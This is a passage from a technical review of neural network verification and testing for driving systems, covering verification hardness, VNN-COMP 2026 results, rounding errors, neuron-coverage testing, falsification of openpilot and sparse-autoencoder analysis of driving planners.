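*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, checking a network's linear pieces one by one is close to the best possible verification method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common but unproved conjecture. A network with *d* inputs and *h* hidden layers of *n* neurons has at most roughly *n*^(*hd*) pieces. A single hidden layer of 100 neurons can produce at most 5,051 pieces with two inputs and about 79 million with five. Each further hidden layer adds another *d* to the exponent.

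Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with one input if the network can have any number of layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that extremely narrow ReLU networks are as hard to verify as wide ones. But verification is easier with one input when the number of layers is small and fixed. This helps explain how a verifier could handle steering networks with 100,000 neurons when only the strength of the fog varied.

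### The limit of bounding neurons one at a time

Bound propagation avoids checking every case by replacing each unstable ReLU with straight lines. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) investigated how tight such bounds can get in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They put the existing methods of this type into one framework and used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds it allows. These were hardly better than the fast approximations. A large gap remained between the input changes the methods could prove harmless and those for which an attack succeeded.

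The problem appears with just two neurons, ReLU(*x* + *y*) and ReLU(*x* − *y*), where *x* and *y* are between −1 and 1. Their outputs add up to at most 2. But each neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are 0.5(*x* + *y* + 2) and 0.5(*x* − *y* + 2). These add up to *x* + 2, which can reach 3. Adjusting the slopes as α-CROWN does cannot help, because only the lower lines have a free slope. The verifier has to split both neurons to lower the bound to 2.

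A year later, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presented a method that gives tighter bounds than this barrier allows while still treating neurons one at a time. It bounds a neuron using its individual inputs instead of only their sum. In the example, ReLU(*x* + *y*) is at most 1 + *y* and ReLU(*x* − *y*) is at most 1 − *y*, so the total is at most 2 without any splitting. A neuron with many inputs has an enormous number of such inequalities, and the program has to select the useful ones. The paper also notes that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than verifying it exactly.

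### Depth and attention

Errors in the bounds also build up from layer to layer. If a neuron's sum lies between −*r* and *r*, the upper line is *r*/2 too high at zero. If errors from earlier layers double the computed range, this error doubles too and carries into the next layer. Some neurons that are always on will also look unstable. Ghalan and colleagues report that making their steering networks deeper, with the same number of neurons, widened the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times, so they added capacity by widening the layers.

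That option is less useful for newer planners, which, as Guan and colleagues describe, have moved from convolutional networks to transformers. A transformer divides an image into patches and computes several lists of numbers for each. In a step called attention, it multiplies a list from one patch by a list from another to get a score for the pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average another set of lists. Both factors in these products depend on the image, so a verifier has to bound the product of two unknowns.

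Products are harder to bound than ReLUs. If *p* and *q* both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear bounds on their product at *p* = *q* = 0 allow any value from −1 to 1, although the true value is 0. For a ReLU over the same range, the bounds at zero allow only values from 0 to 0.5. Splitting the ReLU's range at zero makes its bounds exact on both halves, whereas halving the range of *p* only halves the error in the product's bounds.

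Softmax introduces exponentials and a division. With two scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the weights separately can allow both to be 0.88, for a total of 1.76, even though they must sum to 1.

### What the 2026 competition solved

The organisers of VNN-COMP limit computing time, typically to six hours per benchmark, which leaves about 100 seconds for each vision-transformer case and eight minutes for each traffic-sign classifier case. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on nine benchmarks.

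| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs that vary | Proved safe | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign detector | 100,000 | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifier | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Object detector | – | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
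| Classifier for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The vision transformer is the smallest image network here, yet it has the largest share of unsolved cases. To make it easier to verify, its designers gave it only two or three layers and replaced a step that divides by a value computed from each image with one that uses fixed constants. It classifies about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each case allows every colour value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

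In the traffic-sign classifiers, most weights can only be +1 or −1, and a function that jumps between two values replaces the ReLU. No tool proved any case safe for these classifiers. In the detector benchmark, only two inputs vary, and four tools solved every case.

These shares aren't estimates of how often verification would succeed on ordinary images, because the designers removed the vision transformer and 100-class classifier cases that a CROWN-style calculation could prove without splitting. A baseline called SuperSimple, which runs a counterexample search and then bound propagation without splitting, solved 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track cases, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN.

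A tool called ACT reported all 200 transformer cases safe, and nobody produced a counterexample. This looks better than α,β-CROWN's result but deserves caution, because the benchmark's designers had also removed the images for which a search found a counterexample. A program that always answered "safe" would probably have scored just as well. On another benchmark, where eight of the 72 cases have a counterexample, ACT lost points on seven of those eight.

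### Large networks and tiny input sets

Verification is difficult when neurons switch on or off within the input set. If the set contains a single image, the verifier only has to run the network once, whatever its size. If the set is so small that no neuron switches, the network is one linear formula over the whole set, which is also easy to verify. A small enough set keeps the number of switching neurons low, even in a network with millions of neurons.

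α,β-CROWN can verify VGG-16 by limiting each case to small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel and in others to all of them. A proof establishes that these changes do not alter the classification of that photograph, but it does not cover other photographs. This is still progress. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) described max-pooling, an operation that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, as typically too complicated to verify, and VGG-16 contains several max-pooling layers.

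The robotics benchmark MetaRoom tests whether an image classifier gives the same answer when an indoor camera moves or turns slightly, on networks of up to 7.4 million weights. Three tools solved 99 of its 100 cases, but the sets are small, with movements on the order of 0.00001 m and rotations on the order of 0.00025 degrees either way. Covering one metre of movement and one degree of rotation in pieces of that size would take 50,000 × 2,000 = 100 million proofs for a single scene in fixed lighting.

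How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights encode the function. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute exactly the same outputs with more unstable neurons. The two best tools solved all 120 of its cases, but PyRAT solved only 94, even though the time limit was tripled for the rewritten networks. Conversely, a large network could be easy to verify if most of its neurons never switch between active and inactive over the inputs that matter.

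### Rounding errors

The 2026 competition also produced contradictory results on a cruise controller benchmark with 50 cases. α,β-CROWN proved 34 cases safe, while PyRAT and another tool, Vibecheck, each found counterexamples in 17. These add up to 51, so at least one case must have counted as both safe and unsafe, yet none of the three tools lost points. The likely cause is that the scoring rule allows a tolerance of 0.0001 in a counterexample's output.

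A discrepancy that small hardly matters for a cruise controller, but rounding can also invalidate a proof completely. Take an invented steering network

*u* = 16,777,216 − ReLU(*x* + 16,777,216),

where *x* is again the car's offset to the right, between 0.2 and 1 m. In exact arithmetic *u* = −*x*, so the car always steers back towards the centre, and a verifier can correctly prove that *u* is at most −0.2. But a computer that uses 32-bit numbers can't represent anything between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. It rounds the sum back to 16,777,216, so *u* is always 0 and the car never steers back.

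Ordinary training would not produce such weights, although a malicious supplier could plant them. Smaller errors matter when a proof has little margin. In 2020, Jia and Rinard tested image classifiers on images close to the limit of what a complete verifier could prove. They found small changes that made the running network misclassify the image, even though the verifier had proved that no such changes existed.

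When PyRAT runs on an ordinary processor, it can keep its bounds valid despite rounding. The network in the car may run on different hardware, which can add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Many cars also use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save time and energy. A proof about the original weights does not cover this lower-precision version, so the verifier should analyse the version the car runs.

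### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it, rather than improving the verifier. Ordinary training reduces the error on individual inputs, while certified training also computes bounds on the network's output over a small set around each input and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. Networks trained this way tend to have fewer unstable neurons and narrower bounds. Certified training made the obstacle-avoiding robot in the closed-loop competition much easier to verify.

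This reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers that distinguish ten kinds of object. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, the network classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would classify 66.0% correctly under every permitted change. At 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of the same unaltered images correctly.

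A verifier can run out of time even on these networks. Across six networks and 60,000 cases, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 cases within 1,000 seconds. For changes of 2/255, a wider version of the same network had higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower proved share, 60.3%. It also timed out on 14.3% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the narrower version. That increase is larger than the drop in the proved share, so the wider network may be just as robust and only harder to verify.

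Another approach is distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). Ghalan and colleagues did this because verifying larger networks takes more computation. But their largest student has 95% as many ReLU neurons as its teacher. The student differs in having five layers instead of nine and in receiving a smaller image.

The proofs don't apply to the teacher. If someone proved that the two networks' steering outputs never differ by more than ε over the input set, then widening the student's bounds by ε would give valid bounds for the teacher. But that proof requires analysing the teacher over the whole set, which distillation was meant to avoid. Comparing the two on test images gives only an estimate of ε. The proofs are useful if the student drives the car, but then any loss in driving quality matters too. In fog on the arterial road, the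 teacher drifted 0.47 to 0.51 m, while the student trained on all four conditions drifted up to 0.59 m.

### Faster search

The leading tools all run on graphics processors for speed, but in the worst case a machine 1,000 times as fast can handle only ten more unstable neurons. Better bounds and better choices of which neuron to split have probably helped at least as much as faster hardware.

Writing a fast verifier has become much easier. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and it came second in 2026 with 3,108 solved cases and no wrong answers. Such a tool still needs checking, because a bug can make it report a failure region as safe.

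The competition's SoundnessBench tests for such bugs with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every case in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any "safe" answer pointed to a bug. The 2026 version also includes safe cases. On that version, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples but gave one wrong answer, while SuperSimple's gradient search found no counterexamples. The organisers eventually aim to require every "safe" answer to come with a proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

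### Probabilistic guarantees

Statistical methods work for a network of any size because they only need to run it. The Vanderbilt tools NNV and n2v offer one such method, conformal prediction, for networks too large for their exact methods. Suppose engineers draw 999 random images from the conditions of interest and record how far fog shifts the steering on each. If the next image comes from the same source, each of the 1,000 images is equally likely to have the largest shift. The chance that the new image's shift exceeds all the others is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, regardless of the network's size.

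A controller that makes ten decisions per second could still exceed that limit once every 100 seconds on average. Lowering the chance to one in a billion would take about a billion images. The guarantee also does not identify which images cause the largest errors, and it fails if the car enters conditions that the sample did not represent.

Treating search results as proof is riskier. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples the inputs, searches for extreme outputs and returns "safe" if the range it finds is acceptable. Its developer states that these answers are unsound. On the benchmark with generated images of a car ahead, only five inputs varied, yet SobolBox lost points for two wrong answers. It found ten counterexamples, while the best tools found 12.

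### Is describing the conditions the harder problem?

Ghalan and colleagues argue that formal methods are limited by "the disturbance modeling, not the mathematical solvability". Their results support this for small steering networks, where the bounds took only minutes to compute and loose bounds caused neither of the verifier's two disagreements with the test drives. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* reports a similar difficulty. Its tools could check many properties, but it was hard to find input regions where those properties should be required, and the proofs gave no real guarantee for unseen data.

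But solving was easy in the steering study partly because the researchers used five-layer networks with no functions besides the ReLU and described each disturbance with a single number. They plan to add rain, snow, glare and dust, and combinations of these. If each number's range were split into 16 pieces, a set described by five numbers would need 16⁵, or about a million, pieces at each position on the road. A calculation that now takes three minutes would take about 137 days. A verifier could choose its splits more cleverly, and the researchers acknowledge that a wider set would need tighter bounding methods.

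For vision-language-action models, both problems remain unsolved. A perfect mathematical description of fog would not be enough to verify Alpamayo 1, because a verifier would still have to propagate bounds through dozens of attention layers. Even on a transformer with at most three layers, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the cases undecided.

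## Does measuring neuron activity help testers find failures?

A network that is too large to verify is still easy to run, and every run produces an activation for each neuron. Since 2017, testers have used these activations to choose and judge their tests. The best-known measure is neuron coverage, which Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced in *DeepXplore* (2017). For a set of tests *T* and a threshold *t*,

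neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds *t* for at least one *x* in *T*) / (all neurons).

Measuring neuron activity is an idea adapted from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. If a bug is in a branch that runs only for one particular input value, random tests will almost never reach it, but a coverage report will list the lines they missed. Code coverage doesn't help with a neural network because the same few lines of code process every input. Running three steering networks on ten random images executed all of their code but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of their neurons.

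The analogy has a weakness because a neuron can be active at many strengths. In the invented two-neuron steering network, a single test at an offset of 0.8 m activates both neurons, so coverage is 100% with a threshold of zero. The test passes, yet the network fails at every offset above 0.9 m.

Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues scaled each layer's activations to the range 0 to 1. The original test images covered 78% of the neurons in a PilotNet-type network at a threshold of 0, 13% at 0.2 and 0.7% at 0.75.

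### DeepXplore and DeepTest

DeepXplore needs several networks that do the same job and an image on which they agree. It picks one network as the odd one out and a neuron that no test has activated yet. Then it changes the image in small gradient steps to increase

Σ_(k≠j) *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁*F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂*f*ₙ(*x*).

Here *c* is the class that all the networks initially predicted, *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is network *k*'s confidence in that class, *j* is the network meant to disagree, and *f*ₙ(*x*) is the activation of the chosen neuron. The first two terms push network *j*'s confidence in *c* down while keeping the other networks' confidence high, and the third pushes the neuron's activation over the threshold. To keep the images plausible, the program may make only certain changes, such as brightening or darkening the whole picture or adding specks that resemble dirt on the lens.

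Comparing the outputs of several networks saves people from having to label the new images. If one network steers left and another steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong. The method misses any mistake that all the networks share.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, with 132,057 neurons in total. The three driving networks were variants of PilotNet. DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of them, starting from 2,000 images and changing only the brightness. In one example, a network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, towards a guard rail, on a slightly darker version. On average across all the tasks, the generated inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random test inputs.

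*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network. The researchers applied blur, rotation, fog, rain and other effects to images from a driving competition, assuming that mild changes should barely affect the steering. They counted an error when the squared difference between the network's steering and the human driver's was more than five times its average on unaltered images. They also ran a coverage-guided search that combined effects at random, kept each image that activated new neurons, and reused the effects that produced it.

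Across three steering networks, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. When the researchers looked through them, they judged 130 to be false alarms.

### Disagreement or coverage?

DeepXplore's search combines two goals, and Pei and colleagues measured what the coverage goal adds by switching it off (λ₂ = 0). They did this on networks that read handwritten digits, in three runs of 2,000 starting images each:

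| Run | Disagreements, coverage goal off | Disagreements, goal on | Neuron coverage, off | Neuron coverage, on | Average pixel change, off | Average pixel change, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 238 | 283 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 195 | 253 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 171 | 183 |

The program found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements with the coverage goal on. Pei and colleagues accept this drop because the images became more diverse, and they rightly point out that many errors may all have the same cause. But they measure diversity as the total pixel change from the starting image. In these runs the program could apparently only brighten or darken the whole image, so a higher score mostly means a bigger change in brightness and is little evidence of a new kind of failure.

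Most of the errors DeepTest found also came from image changes that don't require measuring neuron activity. Fog produced 4,448 errors, rain 741 and single simple effects 330. The coverage-guided search produced the other 820, or 13%. These totals don't show which method was more efficient, because the methods used different numbers of images. Tian and colleagues compared guided and unguided images by the coverage they reached, which was up to 22% higher with guidance, but not by errors per image.

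The totals may also exaggerate the variety of failures. One network, Rambo, accounts for 4,112 of the fog errors, which could all reflect a single weakness to fog. Retraining on such images can still help. Another network, Epoch, was retrained on some of the fog and rain images, which were chosen without using coverage. Its mean squared steering error on the remaining fog images then fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

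### Do tests with higher coverage find more failures?

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They took two standard attacks, which search for small image changes that cause errors, and added a term that spreads activation more evenly over each layer, which tends to raise coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, two of them steering networks. For steering, they divided the output into 25 bands, each two degrees wide, and counted a move from one band to another as an error.

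They then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of successful attacks for each network, attack and threshold. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive (0.7 or higher), while 33 were negative. For the steering networks, they ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

This result follows partly from the design, because the program pursues two goals and more weight on coverage leaves less for causing errors. Average attack success fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the highest weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using coverage as a goal when generating tests, but weaker evidence about using it to judge a set of ordinary road images. The researchers note that even in ordinary software, code coverage may not correlate with the number of bugs that tests find.

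Other work supports this. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes earlier successes to the search for adversarial inputs rather than to high coverage. Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided generation with plain gradient-based attacks in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), by Yang, Shi and colleagues, reports that the coverage-guided method in that comparison was less effective.

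### Finer measures and surprise

One response to these criticisms was to measure activity in more detail. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's activation range into *k* sections and counts how many the tests reach. In the two-neuron steering network, the second neuron's activation runs from 0 to 0.4. With four sections, full coverage requires a test that reaches the top section, from 0.3 to 0.4. Only offsets above 0.9 m produce activations that high, so such a test would expose the failure.

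This works because the network has a single input, and the neuron's activation reveals that input's value. In a large network, tests can reach every section of every neuron separately and still miss the combination that causes a failure. Some measures therefore cover pairs of neurons. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), sign-sign coverage checks whether a change in one neuron's sign independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. The measure's computing time grows with the number of pairs of tests times the square of the number of neurons, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). For 1,000 tests and 1,560 neurons, that is about two trillion steps.

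Surprise adequacy takes all the activations in a layer together and measures how far they are from those the training data produced. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, used the formula

surprise(*x*) = √[(*a*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a*(*x*) − μ)],

where *a*(*x*) is the list of activations, μ their average over the training data and *S* their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together. Suppose two neurons both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both activations are 1, the surprise is about 1.0. If one is 1 and the other −1, it is about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

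The researchers tested this at Hyundai, on a network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as lane marking or vehicle. To check such a network, people have to colour in each region by hand, which would cost roughly $300 to $600 per second of video at public prices. Surprise correlated with how well the network did, so engineers could leave the less surprising images unlabelled and save up to half of the labelling cost with little loss of accuracy in the evaluation. However, the method would miss a confident mistake on an ordinary-looking image. The same kind of score could also serve as a warning signal in a moving car.

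Researchers have kept proposing new measures, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists additions from 2022 to 2025. One of the most prominent, Neural Coverage (NLC), adds up the variances and covariances of each layer's activations. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that extra tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4%.

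Kim and colleagues also object more broadly to every coverage measure, because a test set of only rare, difficult cases can reveal many faults while covering little of the network. They therefore recommend judging measures by the real faults they help to find, but no comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet. Networks with deliberately planted mistakes are a substitute. In a small trial with 101 of these networks, the ordinary test images exposed 44. Slightly altered images, which NLC's developers had ranked as the weaker test set, exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumed ranking.

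### Grouping failures by heatmap

Activations may be more useful after a failure than before it. HUDD, a method from *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), sorts images that a network got wrong into groups that may share a cause:

1. For each failed image, it works backwards from the output and gives every neuron a relevance score. If 8 of the 10 units in a neuron's sum came from one earlier neuron, that neuron gets about 80% of the relevance. The scores for one layer form a heatmap.
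2. It calculates the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failed images.
3. It starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It does this separately for each layer.
4. An engineer looks at the groups and tries to work out what the images in each one have in common.

HUDD then picks unlabelled images that resemble those in a group, so that people label only these before retraining. For a network that classifies gaze direction, a group might contain images of gazes near the border between two directions, which would suggest that the training data had too few such images.

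*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) reports that HUDD traced failures to incomplete training data, incomplete class definitions and limitations in the simulator's controls. The paper's own method adds a simulator to help explain the groups. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) studies other ways to form the groups and explains their role in safety analysis, where engineers can estimate how likely each situation is, how much harm it could do and what might prevent it.

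All of these methods sort failures that testers have already found. If no failed image contains snow, the groups can't reveal snow as a cause. A shared heatmap only suggests a cause, and the engineer may misread it. It shows which neurons mattered but not what they stand for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to learn that. To confirm a cause, engineers must change only the suspected factor, such as the gaze angle, and see whether the failure disappears.

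Sometimes the outputs are enough to sort failures usefully. Sural and Rajkumar grouped the worst failures of the planner DiffusionDrive by the rule it broke and found that 448 of the 653 involved leaving the drivable area. Their modified planner, which uses the map to check and adjust paths, reduced these to 154.

### Search without looking inside

A black-box search uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so it can test a complete driving system in closed loop, including the ordinary code around the networks. This helps with failures like Waymo's in construction zones, where the public does not know which part was at fault.

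The simplest kind is scenario search. A program varies details such as the speed and position of another car, keeps the scenarios that came closest to a collision, and varies those again. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) covers many such tools, including AV-Fuzzer. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns from rewards, to control the surroundings step by step. The program gets a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each improbable event, so it looks for the more likely crashes.

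Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one drive out of 10,000, and a tester simulates 10,000 drives with hard braking in half of them. If 50 of those 5,000 drives end in a crash, the crash rate given hard braking is 1%. Multiplying by the real frequency of hard braking gives 0.01 × 0.0001, or one such crash per million drives. With ordinary random simulation, the tester would need about a million drives to see one.

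These methods depend on the simulator and on which quantities the testers choose to vary. A search that varies only the speeds of other cars will not find a planner failure caused by a certain arrangement of cones.

### Falsifying the openpilot network

Openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. In *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification*, Von Stein and Elbaum (2022) searched Openpilot's main network, supercombo, for counterexamples. Their search used gradients, so it was not black-box, but it did not use neuron coverage.

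Most of the difficulty was in adapting the tool, DNNF, to Supercombo before the search could begin. DNNF expected one input and had been tested on networks with at most ten output values. Supercombo has four inputs, including a memory of earlier frames, and 6,472 output values. It also contains an operation DNNF could not read. Adapting the tool took about 80 hours of work and 300 lines of code, most of them for testing the changes.

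The researchers then checked three requirements on ten road images. Faint noise should not change the network's confidence in the lane lines or in the car ahead by more than 10%, or move the nearest lane lines by more than a quarter of a lane width (0.925 m). They ran the search ten times per image for each requirement:

| Requirement | Runs that found a counterexample | Images with a counterexample |
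|---|---|---|
| Confidence in lane lines | 17% | 4 of 10 |
| Position of lane lines | 47% | 6 of 10 |
| Confidence in the car ahead | 58% | 6 of 10 |

In one counterexample, the right lane line moved 1.118 m to the right, so a straight road appeared to bend. The image looked grainy, but a person could still read it easily.

These results violate the stated requirements, but they don't show that a car would leave its lane. The noise is tailored to the network, and a camera is unlikely to record it by chance. DNNF also held the network's memory fixed while changing the image, because it could not vary both together. In a moving car, each frame changes that memory, and later frames might correct the error or make it worse.

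### Comparisons on equal budgets

None of these studies compares a neuron-guided search with a black-box search using the same driving network, computing time and definition of a realistic image. Pei and colleagues used equal numbers of inputs to compare DeepXplore with random selection, but they measured coverage rather than failures. Von Stein and Elbaum report that random noise of the same size barely changed supercombo's output, but they seem to have tried only one noisy version of each image, while each run of their search could take 10,000 steps.

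A useful comparison would also count distinct causes of failure instead of failed images, since thousands of images can share one cause. One way to do this is to plant known faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) planted seven faults, one at a time, in a simulated car and guided the tests by coverage of road situations, not neurons. The guided tests covered more situations than the alternative in the same computing time. But across test sets that covered 38% to 68% of the situations, higher coverage was only weakly related to finding the faults.

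## What do features inside driving planners reveal about their errors?

HUDD's heatmaps don't show what the neurons behind a failure represent. Researchers try to find out with sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally represents one thing, such as a car ahead. Several groups applied the method to driving planners in 2026. It helps find failures only indirectly, by suggesting what to test. For example, if a planner's traffic-light score depends on a "car ahead" feature, a tester has a reason to try a red light on an empty road.

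### Rewriting activations as features

Write *x* for the list of *d* activations that a layer produces for one input. The autoencoder learns a matrix *D* with *m* columns, one for each feature direction, and an encoder that turns *x* into a list *z* of *m* feature strengths, so that

*x* ≈ *Dz*, with few non-zero entries in *z*.

Training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and *Dz* over many inputs. The encoder usually keeps *z* sparse by setting all but its *k* largest entries to zero.

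Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has learned three features: "car ahead" with direction (1, 0), "red light" with direction (0, 1) and "cyclist" with direction (0.6, 0.8). For the activations *x* = (3, 4), both *z* = (3, 4, 0) and *z* = (0, 0, 5) reproduce *x* exactly. If *k* is 1, only the second is allowed, and the autoencoder encodes the scene as a strong "cyclist". If the scene actually contained a car and a red light, that encoding would be wrong, but the mistake could not be detected from the reconstruction error, which would be zero.

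Individual neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers assumed. Researchers usually avoid interpreting them directly because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. But Nick Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, and Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

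The autoencoders for driving planners are small. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) used 384 features, 24 of which can be active at once, for a layer with 384 activations. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) used 256 features with 64 active. Motzkus and Bernhard avoided larger versions partly because their recordings contain many frames of the same scenes, which extra features might memorise.

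### How features get their names

The autoencoder outputs numbered features without names. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly. If 20 such images all show the back of a lorry, "lorry ahead" is a reasonable label. Researchers can also group features that tend to be active together, or trace a feature's activation back to the pixels that contributed most to it.

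A feature can be active without changing the decision. Feature 162, for example, responds to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene that Motzkus and Bernhard examined, it was strongly active and lowered the score of a path going straight, but the planner still chose that path.

A feature's label is a guess from example images, and it should also hold for new ones. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that many features of robot controllers keep one meaning in recordings not used in the fit. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a single feature locates an object in driving images. They studied three driving world models, which combine planning with predicting how a scene will develop, and used small groups of directions as features. For each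 kind of object, they picked the best feature on some drives and tested it on others. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the object's outline and 0 for no match, averaged 0.65 for roads, 0.32 for cars, 0.23 for buses and trucks, and 0.05 for traffic lights.

A traffic light covers few pixels, which makes a high score difficult. Still, a tester can't rely on any one of these features to tell whether a planner has noticed a red light. Using all the features together, the researchers could tell red lights from green ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

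### Testing whether a feature matters

Researchers test whether the planner's output depends on a feature by changing the feature's strength and running the rest of the network again. Ablation sets the strength to zero or to its average, and amplification increases it.

The invented steering network *u* = 1 − ReLU(*x* + 1) + 3·ReLU(*x* − 0.6) illustrates such a test. For a car 1 m right of centre, the output is 0.2, so the car steers further right. Setting the second neuron's activation to zero changes the output to −1, and the car steers back towards the centre. The second neuron is therefore responsible for the wrong command. But the test doesn't show what the neuron represents, and in a larger network the same neuron might be needed for correct commands on other inputs.

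Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a scene with a red light and the same scene with a green one. The researcher runs the network on the green version but copies in one activation from the red version. If the plan changes from driving to stopping, that activation carries information about the light. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that every layer and position needs its own run, so a complete search of a large model takes a lot of compute.

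Circuit analysis combines such tests to work out which features affect which outputs. Motzkus and Bernhard first estimate the influence of every feature *i* on every output *f* as

(∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢ) × (*z*ᵢ − average of *z*ᵢ),

which takes far less computing than a separate run for each feature. In the steering network, the second neuron's slope is 3 and its activation is 0.4, so with zero as the baseline the estimate is 1.2. This is exactly the change from 0.2 to −1, because the output is linear in that activation. In a deep network the estimate can be wrong, so they set the most promising features to their averages one at a time and measure the real effect. They then keep only the links that are strong compared with the strongest one for the same output.

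### A "car ahead" feature in the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to GTRS, the planner that picks from a list of thousands of paths. GTRS has a separate scoring head for each driving rule, so they could see which features affect each score, such as those for collisions and traffic lights. They found that a group of features that respond to a car ahead affected every head. For paths that would hit the car ahead, these features influenced the collision heads much more strongly, as they should.

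One of these features, number 58, also influenced the traffic-light score. According to the researchers, a car close ahead often means a queue at a junction, so the planner learned to associate the two.

This is an example of shortcut learning, also called causal confusion, in which a model relies on a correlation in its training data instead of the actual cause. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes it as an open problem in end-to-end driving. Another common shortcut is the car's own past motion. Human drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a second ago, so a planner that continues the past motion does very well in open-loop tests, as *CausalVAD* (2026) notes. But the planner will do badly when something new requires the car to brake.

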